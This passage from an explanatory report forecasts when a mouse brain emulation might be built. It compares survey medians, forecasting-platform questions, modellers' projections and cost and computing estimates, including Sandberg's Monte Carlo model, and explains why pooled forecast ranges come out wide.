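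The median date for a mouse emulation is only 20 years after the worm's, although a mouse has more than 200,000 times as many neurons. The human median is another 60 years later, and a human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. Neuron counts alone would not suggest this pattern, but it would make sense if respondents think worm emulation is held up mainly by not knowing which biological details matter, and human emulation by the brain's size and by limits on experiments with living people.

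### Who answered, and who asked

Only 230 people finished the questionnaire. The questions about emulation were in the fifth of its six parts, so the dates probably come from closer to 230 answers than 312. Random error is still small with that many answers. If the 230 were a random sample, the true median would very likely lie between about the 100th and 130th answers when sorted by date.

The respondents weren't a random sample, since more than nine in ten of those invited didn't reply. The invitation described a survey on the neuroscience of memory and didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to open it. The payment probably also attracted some people without strong views. But about a quarter of those who started dropped out, and some may have done so because they found questions about digital brains silly, which would leave a more sympathetic group. Those who finished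 and those who dropped out didn't differ significantly in age, education, publications or type of research, though none of these measures what they think of emulation.

Most respondents also came from a conference where many people build models of the brain. Neuroscientists who study, say, the chemistry of a single receptor might give later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues recommend repeating the survey at broader conferences. They treat the 33 memory researchers as a check on this problem, but that group is too small to be a very strong check.

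Kendziorra, McKenzie and Zeleznikow-Johnston, who ran the survey, all have reason to welcome a finding that preserved brains retain what matters. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation in Switzerland. Biostasis means preserving people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. McKenzie, of Apex Neuroscience in Oregon, and Zeleznikow-Johnston, of Monash University in Melbourne, co-wrote a 2024 paper on brain preservation as a possible bridge to future medicine. Zeleznikow-Johnston also wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*.

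Their interest bears more on the questions about preserved brains than on the dates. A preserved brain can be stored until emulation arrives, so the case for preservation depends little on whether that happens in 2065 or 2165. The researchers also published the full questionnaire and reported results that don't help their case, such as the median memory researcher giving only a 30% chance that a preserved brain keeps enough information to decode some memories. The median in the conference group was 50%, although the difference could be due to chance. They did ask respondents to imagine perfect preservation, which favors their case, and they acknowledge that real brains often deteriorate first. None of this obviously biases the mouse date in either direction.

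### Whether emulation is possible at all

Respondents also imagined having a complete structural map of one preserved brain, together with recordings of brain activity from other animals of the same species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory use these to build an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also made detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells.

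The respondents behind these medians may form a sceptical group and a hopeful one, as they did on decoding memories. A statistical test supports that split (p = 0.011). People who doubted that anyone could decode memories from a preserved brain also tended to doubt that anyone could build an emulation from one. The respondents seem not to have realised how divided they were, since their guesses about other neuroscientists' answers correlated strongly with their own opinions (0.76).

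The 62% figure is hard to reconcile with the dates, including the median 90% year of 2095 for the mouse. A neuroscientist who thinks there is a 38% chance that nobody can ever emulate a mouse can't name a year by which an emulation is 90% likely. Her 50% year would also have to be late, because by then she would need to be about 81% sure that an emulation would exist if it were possible at all (0.50 / 0.62 ≈ 0.81).

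There are several possible explanations. The medians for the two questions may come from different people. Some respondents may expect researchers to use a method that the questionnaire didn't describe. Or respondents may have applied a looser standard when they gave dates than when they thought about memories. The last explanation is plausible, because some respondents commented that it was unclear what counted as an emulation. If it is right, 2065 is partly a date for something easier than the definition requires, and the date for a true copy of one particular mouse should be later.

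Only 10.3% of those who replied gave a human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that the 2024 fruit fly model may have made respondents more optimistic, although it reproduced instinctive behaviour and no individual memories.

### Two older polls

Earlier expert polls gave no date for a mouse emulation, and they are of limited use as substitutes. AI Impacts describes one that the sociologist William Bainbridge reported in 2005. He asked 26 people when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. Their median answer was 2085. The respondents had contributed to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science might combine, and few worked on AI.

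Bainbridge's date of 2085 is 40 years earlier than the neuroscientists' date for a human emulation, but his milestone is easier to reach. It requires only the means to build the machine, and decades could pass before anyone builds it. The machine also needn't copy a brain, so an AI with a different design could qualify. Even if Bainbridge's experts were right, a mouse emulation need not come before 2085, because engineers could build such an AI without ever emulating a mouse.

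For the second poll, *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 questionnaires at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents' median year for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. They gave no dates for emulation, but they did say how closely they expected the first human-level machine to resemble biology. Of the 32 who answered, eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, twelve expected a machine substantially inspired by the brain, and twelve expected a completely artificial one. With so few answers, Sandberg and Bostrom couldn't distinguish this result from an even three-way split, and they warned readers to treat the whole poll with great caution.

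Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name any milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Suggestions included emulations of a simple mammal, a dog and a monkey, as well as mouse-level machine intelligence, whether emulated or not. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024, by contrast, put 60 years between a mouse emulation and a human one. Both views could be right, since the lessons of a mouse emulation might help engineers build human-level AI long before anyone could emulate a human brain. But AI has advanced a long way since Sandberg and Bostrom's survey without any mammal emulation.

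### Forecasting platforms

No forecasting platform seems to have a question on the date of a mouse brain emulation. The nearest is a Metaculus question on milestones in mapping and reconstructing the brain of a mouse or a larger animal, which had only five forecasters. It is listed as a related question on Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped and revealed* (2021). Even with more forecasters, the mapping question wouldn't give a date for an emulation, because a map is only one part of an emulation.

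Far more people have forecast a human brain emulation than a mouse one. In late October 2025, the median forecast from 173 people on the Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a 50% interval from January 2042 to 2207.

A mouse emulation will almost certainly come before a human one, so anyone who gives even odds of a human emulation by 2073 should give at least even odds of a mouse emulation by then. This is consistent with the neuroscientists' estimate of 2065, but also with earlier dates. Subtracting the neuroscientists' 60-year gap between mouse and human emulations from 2073 doesn't give a better estimate, because the result is 2013, which has already passed.

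Metaculus forecasters expect a human brain emulation sooner than neuroscientists do. Their median date is slightly earlier than 2075, the year by which the typical neuroscientist gives one only a 10% chance. The forecast alone doesn't show why they differ. The forecasters may expect AI to speed up the research, have a less demanding emulation in mind, or know less about the difficulties.

Metaculus also has two questions about the worm *C. elegans*, and the forecasts depend heavily on how success is defined. In *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded*, 112 forecasters gave a 30% chance in October 2024 that someone would have "uploaded" the worm by 2030 to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists. The forecast was later 33%, with 115 forecasters. The other question is about a digital model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy. Ten forecasters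 put that at 2063, about when the median neuroscientist expects a mouse emulation.

The neuroscientists gave a 10% chance of a worm emulation by 2035, so a 30% or 33% chance by 2030 is much more optimistic. The date of 2063 is much more pessimistic than their median of 2045. Ten volunteers are too few to put much weight on, but the date from a platform question about the mouse would probably also depend on the criteria. It could move by decades depending on whether the model had to satisfy a panel or match nearly everything a mouse does.

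Emulation now looks unlikely to produce the first human-level machine. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. A smaller group of 88 also gave a 1% chance that mind uploading would happen before AGI. In 2011, a quarter of the conference respondents had thought the first such machine would most likely be extremely close to biology. The share of people who choose an option isn't a probability, so the comparison is loose, but opinion has clearly moved away from emulation.

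The 1% mostly reflects how soon forecasters expect AI. Their median forecast for general AI is the early 2030s, while they give a human brain emulation only about a 25% chance by January 2042. A forecaster could hold both views and still expect a mouse brain emulation within fifteen years.

### Dates from people who build brain models

People working directly on emulation tend to give earlier dates. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to it, or at most about 5,000 counting those who do overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

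Schons, who led that report, gives the clearest dates for a mouse. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (October 2025), he gave an optimistic and a more conservative projection, and he gave similar dates in his 2026 essay for Asimov Press. The table lists these dates with two other recent statements.

| Source | Fly or larval zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, October 2025 | 3 to 8 years | Mid-2030s, or 10 to 20 years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
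| Schons, 2026 | 3 to 8 years | 2030s, or up to 10 years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| The Decoder, March 2026, on Eon Systems' plans | Claims to have emulated a fly | Within two years | Long-term goal |
| Allen Institute, May 2026 | 3 to 8 years | No date | A few decades |

The three mentions of "3 to 8 years" all repeat one estimate. The Allen Institute's article describes the report that Schons led, and Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote that report, builds mouse brain models at the institute. Schons says the estimate came from dozens of conversations with experts and from guesses based on technological trends. Counted from October 2025, it puts a fly emulation between 2028 and 2033, more than ten years before the median neuroscientist expects one of the much smaller worm, although Schons would say that the worm's twisting makes it unusually hard to record.

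Eon Systems' plan would produce an emulated mouse by about March 2028. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross argues that if an emulated fly brain can now control a virtual body and respond to what the body senses, emulating a mouse differs only in scale, according to ITC.ua's Ukrainian-language article *ШІ навпаки*. But most of the virtual fly's movement came from its body model, so the premise is doubtful. Scale would be a serious problem anyway, because Eon built on an existing map of the fly's brain and nobody has a comparable map of a whole mouse brain. As a start-up, Eon also has commercial reasons to announce an early date.

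Specialists don't all agree. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises talks from a two-day meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome, who co-developed the preservation method described in the neuroscientists' questionnaire, discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin "in the next century", which could mean the 2100s or any time in the next hundred years. Zanichelli, who later co-wrote the 2025 report, doubted that researchers could reconstruct a human brain in faithful detail from either wiring maps or recordings from brain implants.

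### Why the modellers expect it sooner

Part of the difference arises because Schons's mid-2030s date is an optimistic projection, while the survey's 2065 is a median. His conservative projection, made in October 2025, is roughly 2045 to 2055, which falls between the survey's 10% and 50% years. A typical neuroscientist would call that early but possible. But his optimistic date is about ten years before the survey's 10% year.

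The two estimates also cover different kinds of emulation. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many animals. He says his fly, fish and human estimates don't cover a model of a specific individual with its memories and personality, and nothing suggests that his mouse estimate does. The survey's definition, however, requires behaviour indistinguishable from that of the original animal. A generic mouse emulation in 2045 would therefore be compatible with a copy of a particular mouse in 2065.

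His dates are also conditional, and the optimistic one assumes generous funding for the earlier steps and no major setbacks. For example, if a well-funded programme would have a 60% chance of emulating a mouse by 2045, and there is a 40% chance that anyone will fund one in time, the overall chance by 2045 is about 24% (0.6 × 0.4), assuming a mouse emulation is very unlikely without such a programme. A modeller who says "probably by 2045, if we get the money" and a neuroscientist who says "probably not by 2045" may therefore agree about the science.

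Some disagreement probably remains, partly because of who chooses to work in the field. Someone who thinks a mouse emulation is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it, so the few hundred people in the field mostly expect results sooner. Many of them also need funders to share that expectation. Schons's guide proposes budgets for the next steps, and Shiu, another of the report's authors, is a senior scientist at Eon.

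Dismissing the modellers' dates on these grounds would be unfair. Schons says he found the idea of brain emulation absurd in 2023 and changed his mind after a year of research. The specialists also know about recent advances in brain mapping that a typical neuroscientist may not follow. Some of these came after the survey closed, including Google's PATHFINDER software for tracing neurons, which appeared in May 2025.

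The survey provides a little evidence on whether such knowledge makes people more optimistic. Respondents who rated themselves more expert in neural modelling gave slightly higher chances of decoding memories from a preserved brain, but the correlation was weak (0.14) and could be due to chance. If the correlation were equally weak for dates, expertise alone would explain little of the gap. But respondents rated their knowledge of modelling in general, and few can have worked on emulation itself.

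The modellers' optimism also depends on software that can predict how neurons behave from their shapes, connections and molecules. Schons's date in the 2030s requires such software because he expects researchers to need 20 to 50 years to record the activity of a whole mouse brain as completely as they can map its wiring. He calls the idea a theory that might fail entirely. A neuroscientist who doubts that software can predict activity from structure has good reason to give a much later date. The survey's respondents made a similar distinction, raising their estimate from 40% to 62% for an animal whose own brain cells researchers had recorded.

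Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up the work. If general AI arrives in the early 2030s, as Metaculus's forecasters expect, most of the research on a mouse emulation will happen afterwards. A forecaster who thinks AI will multiply the speed of laboratory science should give a date well before 2065. Schons gives early dates but is sceptical that AI will have this effect. He expects it to help a great deal with some steps, but argues that researchers will still have to handle tissue and wait for chemical processes to finish. The neuroscientists answered in 2024 without instructions about what to assume, so their median reflects whatever views of AI they held.

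Past forecasts don't show which group to trust. The date Markram promised was far too early. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looks back at a 2014 collection of essays by leading brain researchers and asks whether ten-year forecasting exercises ever work. One of his conclusions is "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology". But such mistakes could easily make a date too late if the cost of mapping brains keeps falling as fast as it has.

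The modellers' dates are easier to check. Schons expects a mouse brain emulation in the mid-2030s, provided that researchers first succeed in emulating a smaller brain, which he expects between 2028 and 2033. If that takes until 2033, the mouse emulation would have to follow within about two years, even though it needs roughly 500 times as many neurons.

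## Estimates built from the required parts: wiring, recording, modelling and computing

Another way to forecast when a mouse brain emulation will work is to list the parts it needs, estimate when each will be ready and combine the estimates. A reader who doubts one of the estimates can change it and see how much the forecast date shifts.

Lists of the required parts differ slightly. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) names four technologies for a human emulation: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and its surroundings. For a mouse, the hard parts are a wiring map, recordings of brain activity (or a substitute for them), a way to turn these into a working model, and a computer to run it. The virtual body is probably easier. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that even a virtual human body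 wouldn't delay emulation.

### Wiring

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons, 20 microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and the images would fill about 500 petabytes. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) gives a breakdown adapted from the Wellcome report.

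| Step | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200 to 300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons by software | $800 million | 2 years |
| Human proofreading | $7 to 21 billion | 7 to 15 years |

Proofreading costs so much because the tracing software splits some neurons and merges others, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. The estimate comes to $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the work would take about 100,000 person-years, or 15 years for about 6,700 people.

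Even a hundred thousand person-years may be too low, because it allows less than three hours per neuron, and Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to proofread. He puts the current price in rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. The true gap is probably smaller, because most of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum and many of those are tiny.

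Software has since taken over much of this work. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on corrections people had already made to a map of the fly's nervous system. They found it could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at 20% of the cost. The program also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken one person four years, but this raised the completeness of the map's connections by only 1.3 percentage points.

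Google's PATHFINDER could save much more. It learned from thousands of verified neurons what real ones look like, and it rejects a proposed join between two fragments if the result looks implausible. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would lower the Wellcome estimate to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that the latest methods make the two costs comparable.

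The reduction in work could be smaller for a whole brain. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain, which is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, would take about 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of human work, they amount to 3,700 person-years, a 27-fold reduction from Wellcome's figure. Nobody has yet tried the method on a whole mouse brain.

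Payne's nonprofit, E11 Bio, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method makes each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags, which act as a coloured barcode. Researchers then swell the tissue with a polymer until its fine structure is visible under an ordinary light microscope, a technique called expansion microscopy. Eighteen tags give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. That is far fewer than the mouse brain's 70 million neurons, but the software mainly needs to distinguish neurons that lie close together.

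Researchers' dates for a complete mouse connectome reflect how much they trust these methods. In 2023, Wellcome recommended that the field aim for one within 10 to 15 years, or by 2033 to 2038. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years. Payne predicted in December 2024 that it could happen in five. Schons also thinks five years is possible, for about $100 million, though later in the same essay he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The five-year dates require prompt funding and new methods that work on far larger tissue volumes than anyone has tried.

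### How long a hundredfold fall in cost takes

According to Schons, a billion-dollar mouse connectome requires a total cost of about $10 per neuron. Proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron, so the cost has to fall at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold fall takes about 6.6 halvings (log₂ 100), which is about 13 years if the cost halves every two years, or 27 if it halves every four.

| Cost halves every | Time for a hundredfold fall | Date, starting from 2026 |
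|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5 years | 2031 |
| 2 years | 13 years | 2039 |
| 4 years | 27 years | 2053 |
| 5.2 years | 34 years | 2060 |

The top row is the pace implied by Payne's prediction of a hundredfold fall in five years. The bottom row is roughly the historical pace, since the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 for recent projects on small animals. That comparison mixes species, and a mouse neuron is much harder to trace than a worm's.

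Costs can also fall suddenly. If PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving holds for a whole mouse brain, a single advance will have achieved most of the hundredfold fall in proofreading costs. A forecaster extrapolating the historical trend in 2024 would not have predicted it.

### Recording

Researchers can take years to map a brain's wiring because they work on dead tissue, but they have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. No foreseeable method can do this for every neuron in a mouse.

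The largest recordings, which cover about a million neurons, use microscopes to watch neurons that glow when active. But brain tissue scatters light, and the common two-photon microscope can image only 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into the mouse brain, which is several millimetres deep. The usual fluorescent indicators respond to calcium and are too slow to show every spike. Faster indicators, which respond to voltage, have so far worked for only tens of thousands of neurons at once.

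Electrodes can detect single spikes, but an implanted array usually picks up no more than about 1,000 neurons. Covering the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take at least 70,000 arrays, and each one damages the tissue it passes through. Neither method measures more than a few of the hundreds of chemical signals that also affect how neurons behave.

Measuring 70 million neurons 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second. The best optical recordings measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second, roughly 700 times fewer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), which summarizes the material behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, says the field's capacity to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, a 700-fold increase would take about 41 years, until the late 2060s. This estimate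 assumes the trend continues, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that physical limits may cap the number of neurons anyone can record at once.

A mouse emulation before then would have to rely on software that predicts brain activity from structure, and Schons's date in the 2030s depends on such software. Researchers would first record a small animal's brain activity and map the same brain, then train the software to predict the activity from the map. Once it worked for flies and fish, they would adapt it to the mouse and check its predictions against partial recordings.

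Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google have begun to collect the necessary data together. After hundreds of attempts, the researchers recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the wiring map in 2026.

It's unclear whether this approach will work. The worm's wiring hasn't been enough to emulate it, so Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. His colleague Ila Fiete sees promise in early models that use a connectome to infer what individual neurons do. But these models also relied on knowing the circuit's function, which nobody knows for most of the brain. Schons adds that researchers may need hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few.

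Forecasters have little to extrapolate from when estimating progress in software that predicts brain activity from structure, because such software has barely any history. The cost per neuron and the number of neurons per recording have both been tracked for decades.

### Computing

Computers are the part closest to ready. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each simulated mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For 70 million neurons, this comes to about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ calculations a second) and one to two terabytes. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia processor, can calculate that fast but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take four to seven of them to hold the model.

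Schons gives the same memory requirement but a speed of 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, which is 50 to 100 times higher. This difference hardly affects the estimated date, because a university could afford either machine. Moving data between processors is likely to be a bigger problem than raw speed.

These figures are for simple neuron models, and a more detailed model could need vastly more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 when a million-dollar computer could run a human brain in real time at each level of detail. They estimated that a mouse brain, which has about 0.1% as many synapses, could be run 11 years earlier if computing gets cheaper at the pace of supercomputers, or 19 years earlier at the slower pace of ordinary machines. Subtracting those years from their human dates gives the mouse dates below.

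| Level of detail | Calculations per second for a mouse | Earliest year, faster trend | Earliest year, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 5: currents and voltages within neurons | 10¹⁹ | 2022 | 2049 |
| 6: neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 8: states of protein complexes | 10²⁴ | 2041 | 2081 |
| 10: single molecules | 10⁴⁰ | 2100 | 2182 |

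A billion-dollar computer would bring each date forward by another 11 or 19 years, depending on the trend. Computing is no obstacle at level 4, but at level 10 it rules out a mouse emulation this century on either trend unless someone spends far more than a million dollars. Which biological details matter therefore affects the computing date as well as the modelling date.

### Combining the parts

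Suppose that wiring, modelling and computing each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

Suppose three required parts each have a 50% chance of being ready. The chance that all three are ready is 12.5% if they are independent, and 50% if they are fully correlated, meaning that either all are ready or none is. Two forecasters who give each part the same odds could therefore differ by a factor of four on the emulation. If the parts are independent, each would need about a 79% chance of being ready for the emulation to have a 50% chance.

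The truth probably lies between these extremes, because the parts share some causes, such as money. Imagine a 50% chance that a government funds a large programme. With the programme, each part has an 80% chance of being ready by 2050, and without it, 20%. Each part still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three are ready is now

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ ≈ 26%.

This is about twice the independent figure, which means that a forecaster who multiplies the separate chances together will often be too pessimistic.

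### Sandberg's simulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combined these parts to forecast human brain emulation. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result. It repeats this many times, and the spread of results is the forecast. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each in the following way.

1. Pick the level of detail an emulation needs, from a bell curve centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, with a spread of about one level. Convert this into the computing power required.
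2. Pick a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1 to 10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion.
3. Pick a future for computer prices by resampling historical data and fitting an S-shaped curve, in which progress eventually levels off. The hardware date is when the budget first buys enough power.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins.
5. Pick how long scanning takes, from a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years, turning any negative number positive. Add this to the starting year.
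6. Pick how long it takes to learn to turn scans into working models, from a much wider curve with a standard deviation of 30 years. Add this to the same starting year.
7. Take the latest of the three dates.

In one imaginary run, computers become powerful enough in 2051. Serious research starts in 2030. Scanning takes 12 years, finishing in 2042, and the neuroscience takes 35, finishing in 2065. The emulation needs all three, so it arrives in 2065, and faster scanning would not make it arrive sooner.

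Across the runs that produced an emulation, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040. Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The 2064 median leaves out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never became good enough. Including them, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% in the early 2070s. Sandberg warns against taking the 20% seriously as an estimate, but any citation of 2064 should still mention that emulation may never happen.

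Sandberg's 2014 paper gives a 50% chance of human brain emulation by 2064. His 2008 roadmap with Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical models of neurons are detailed enough. The 2064 date does not confirm the neuroscientists' median of 2065, which is for a mouse brain.

Sandberg also tried other ways of projecting computer prices.

| Data and curve | Median | Middle half of dates | Computers never good enough |
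|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, S-shaped curve | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Older data, S-shaped curve | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential curve with no ceiling | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

The exponential curve gives the latest date even though it never levels off, because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg says the alternatives don't change his conclusions drastically. That may be true of his broader point that emulation could go from negligible to important within a few decades, but a shift of 51 years is drastic for anyone who wants a date.

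The model would need new inputs to date a mouse emulation. A mouse needs about a thousandth of the computing power, so the hardware would be ready sooner, but the model's scanning and neuroscience times don't depend on brain size. If hardware is the last part to arrive, a mouse emulation should come well before a human one and give plenty of warning. If neuroscience is last, computers may already be powerful enough for a human brain when someone works out how to model a mouse, and the two emulations could arrive close together. The neuroscientists' 60-year gap fits better with hardware arriving last, though they may also have been considering the difficulty of scanning a much larger brain.

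Sandberg says the model is in many ways a combination of his own guesses and should be taken "with a great deal of salt". The guess about neuroscience is especially weak because forecasters usually estimate how long a project will take from how long similar ones took, and nobody will know which projects are similar until the work is well under way.

### Money, unknown biology and AI

Sandberg's model leaves out the possibility that nobody will pay for the work. In it, serious research always starts within 30 years, and the budget limits only the computer, not the scanning. This is a large omission, because *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts a mouse emulation project in its category of $1 billion or more, and Schons says the cost could easily be ten times higher. The same summary puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. It presumably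 defines the field narrowly, but by that figure even a $1 billion project would use up two years of the field's funding.

A forecaster can account for funding by moving the starting date. A billion-dollar programme that takes 20 years would produce an emulation in 2050 if it began in 2030, but in 2065 if politicians or donors waited until 2045 to fund it.

Sandberg also assumes that researchers can eventually turn a scan into a working model. If the brain isn't computable, or if scans can't capture what matters, there will be no emulation. He leaves this possibility out because nobody can estimate its probability, and because it doesn't affect the date if emulation is feasible. But it lowers the chance of an emulation by any given year, so someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the project is impossible would multiply every probability in the forecast by 0.7.

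A parts list can also leave out something the emulation turns out to need, such as a map of hormones or glia. Adding a fourth independent part with a 50% chance of being ready by 2050 would halve the earlier 12.5% to about 6%. But an estimate can also be too pessimistic if it is based on one particular method. The Wellcome estimate was based on using electron microscopes and human proofreaders, and within two years researchers were developing alternatives to both.

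AI is the hardest factor to include in these estimates. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought it could speed up the arrival of emulations. They still expected that any whole-brain emulation would probably come in the distant future, after human-level AI, or both, and cited scanning technology and computing among the constraints. AI has already made proofreading much cheaper, and a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute is building AI agents to help map the brain's wiring. Machine learning is also well suited to predicting activity from structure, but progress on that task depends on data that researchers can collect only from real animals.

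How much AI shortens a project depends on the steps it can't speed up. Suppose a mouse brain emulation project would take 20 years, with 12 years of analysis and programming followed by 8 years of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis and programming ten times faster, the project takes 9.2 years. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would still take 8 years because of the laboratory work.

More equipment can speed up some laboratory steps. The Wellcome estimate of five years for imaging is based on 20 microscopes, and 100 microscopes could in principle finish in one year. Preparing tissue and raising animals are harder to speed up.

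## Why the ranges are wide and how to read them

The typical neuroscientist in the 2024 survey gives a 10% chance of a mouse brain emulation by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2095. This fifty-year gap may arise because each respondent is unsure, or because respondents are each fairly sure but disagree with one another. They may also have different events in mind, because one takes "emulation" to mean a copy of a particular mouse and another any program that behaves like a mouse.

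These causes have different remedies. Experiments on which biological details matter could narrow an individual's range, but people who interpret the evidence differently may still disagree. Making the question more precise takes almost no effort and can remove the spread that comes from people reading it differently.

It isn't always obvious which cause is at work. Some respondents who agreed that memories lie mainly in synaptic connections told Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues that their answer was "wild speculation", so an answer that looks firm can hide a lot of doubt. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that, of the 89 people who replied, five thought researchers already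 understood enough and 19 thought they never would. Each person chose a single option, so the spread shows only how the answers differed between people and not how sure any of them was.

### How pooling can widen a range

Suppose Ana is certain that a mouse emulation will arrive between 2035 and 2045, and thinks each year in that decade equally likely. Her 80% interval is 2036 to 2044. Ben is just as certain that it will arrive between 2085 and 2105, and his 80% interval is 2087 to 2103.

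An organiser who wants a single forecast might average their probabilities for each year. Ana gives a 20% probability by 2037 and Ben gives zero, so the average is 10%. Ana gives 100% by 2101 and Ben gives 80%, so the average is 90%. The pooled 80% interval therefore runs from 2037 to 2101. It is 64 years wide, while Ana's is 8 and Ben's is 16, and it includes 2060, which both rule out.

The organiser could instead average the two experts' years, which gives mid-2061 for the 10% year and mid-2073 for the 90% year. This interval is only 12 years wide, and both experts are certain the emulation won't arrive in it.

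Large surveys face the same choice. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities, as the organiser first did. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) took the median probability for each year and got a narrower range, but he has little confidence that his method is better. Averaging the years gave unusable results because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 10% chance that machines could do every job was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40 years.

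AI researchers are split on that question, as Ana and Ben are. Adamczewski plotted the researchers' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty.

Readers can also mistake a narrow band on a chart for agreement. Grace and colleagues drew a 95% confidence interval around their average curve, and it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They say it narrowed because having more respondents made the average more precise, not because opinions had converged. Adamczewski suggests showing the middle half of respondents instead. When he combined the questions on tasks and jobs, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that machines could do everything by 2048. A quarter of the researchers gave less than 1%, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

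### Why distant milestones have wider ranges

The neuroscientists' ranges grow quickly from one animal to the next. The table counts the years from 2024, when they answered.

| Animal | Years to the 10% date | Years to the 90% date | Width in years | 90% wait divided by 10% wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 11 | 31 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Mouse | 21 | 71 | 50 | 3.4 |
| Human | 51 | 176 | 125 | 3.5 |

The human range is more than six times as wide as the worm's, but in each case the later date is about three times as far off as the earlier one. Uncertainty about the speed of progress would produce this pattern. If a project needs W units of work and the field completes r units a year, it takes

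T = W / r

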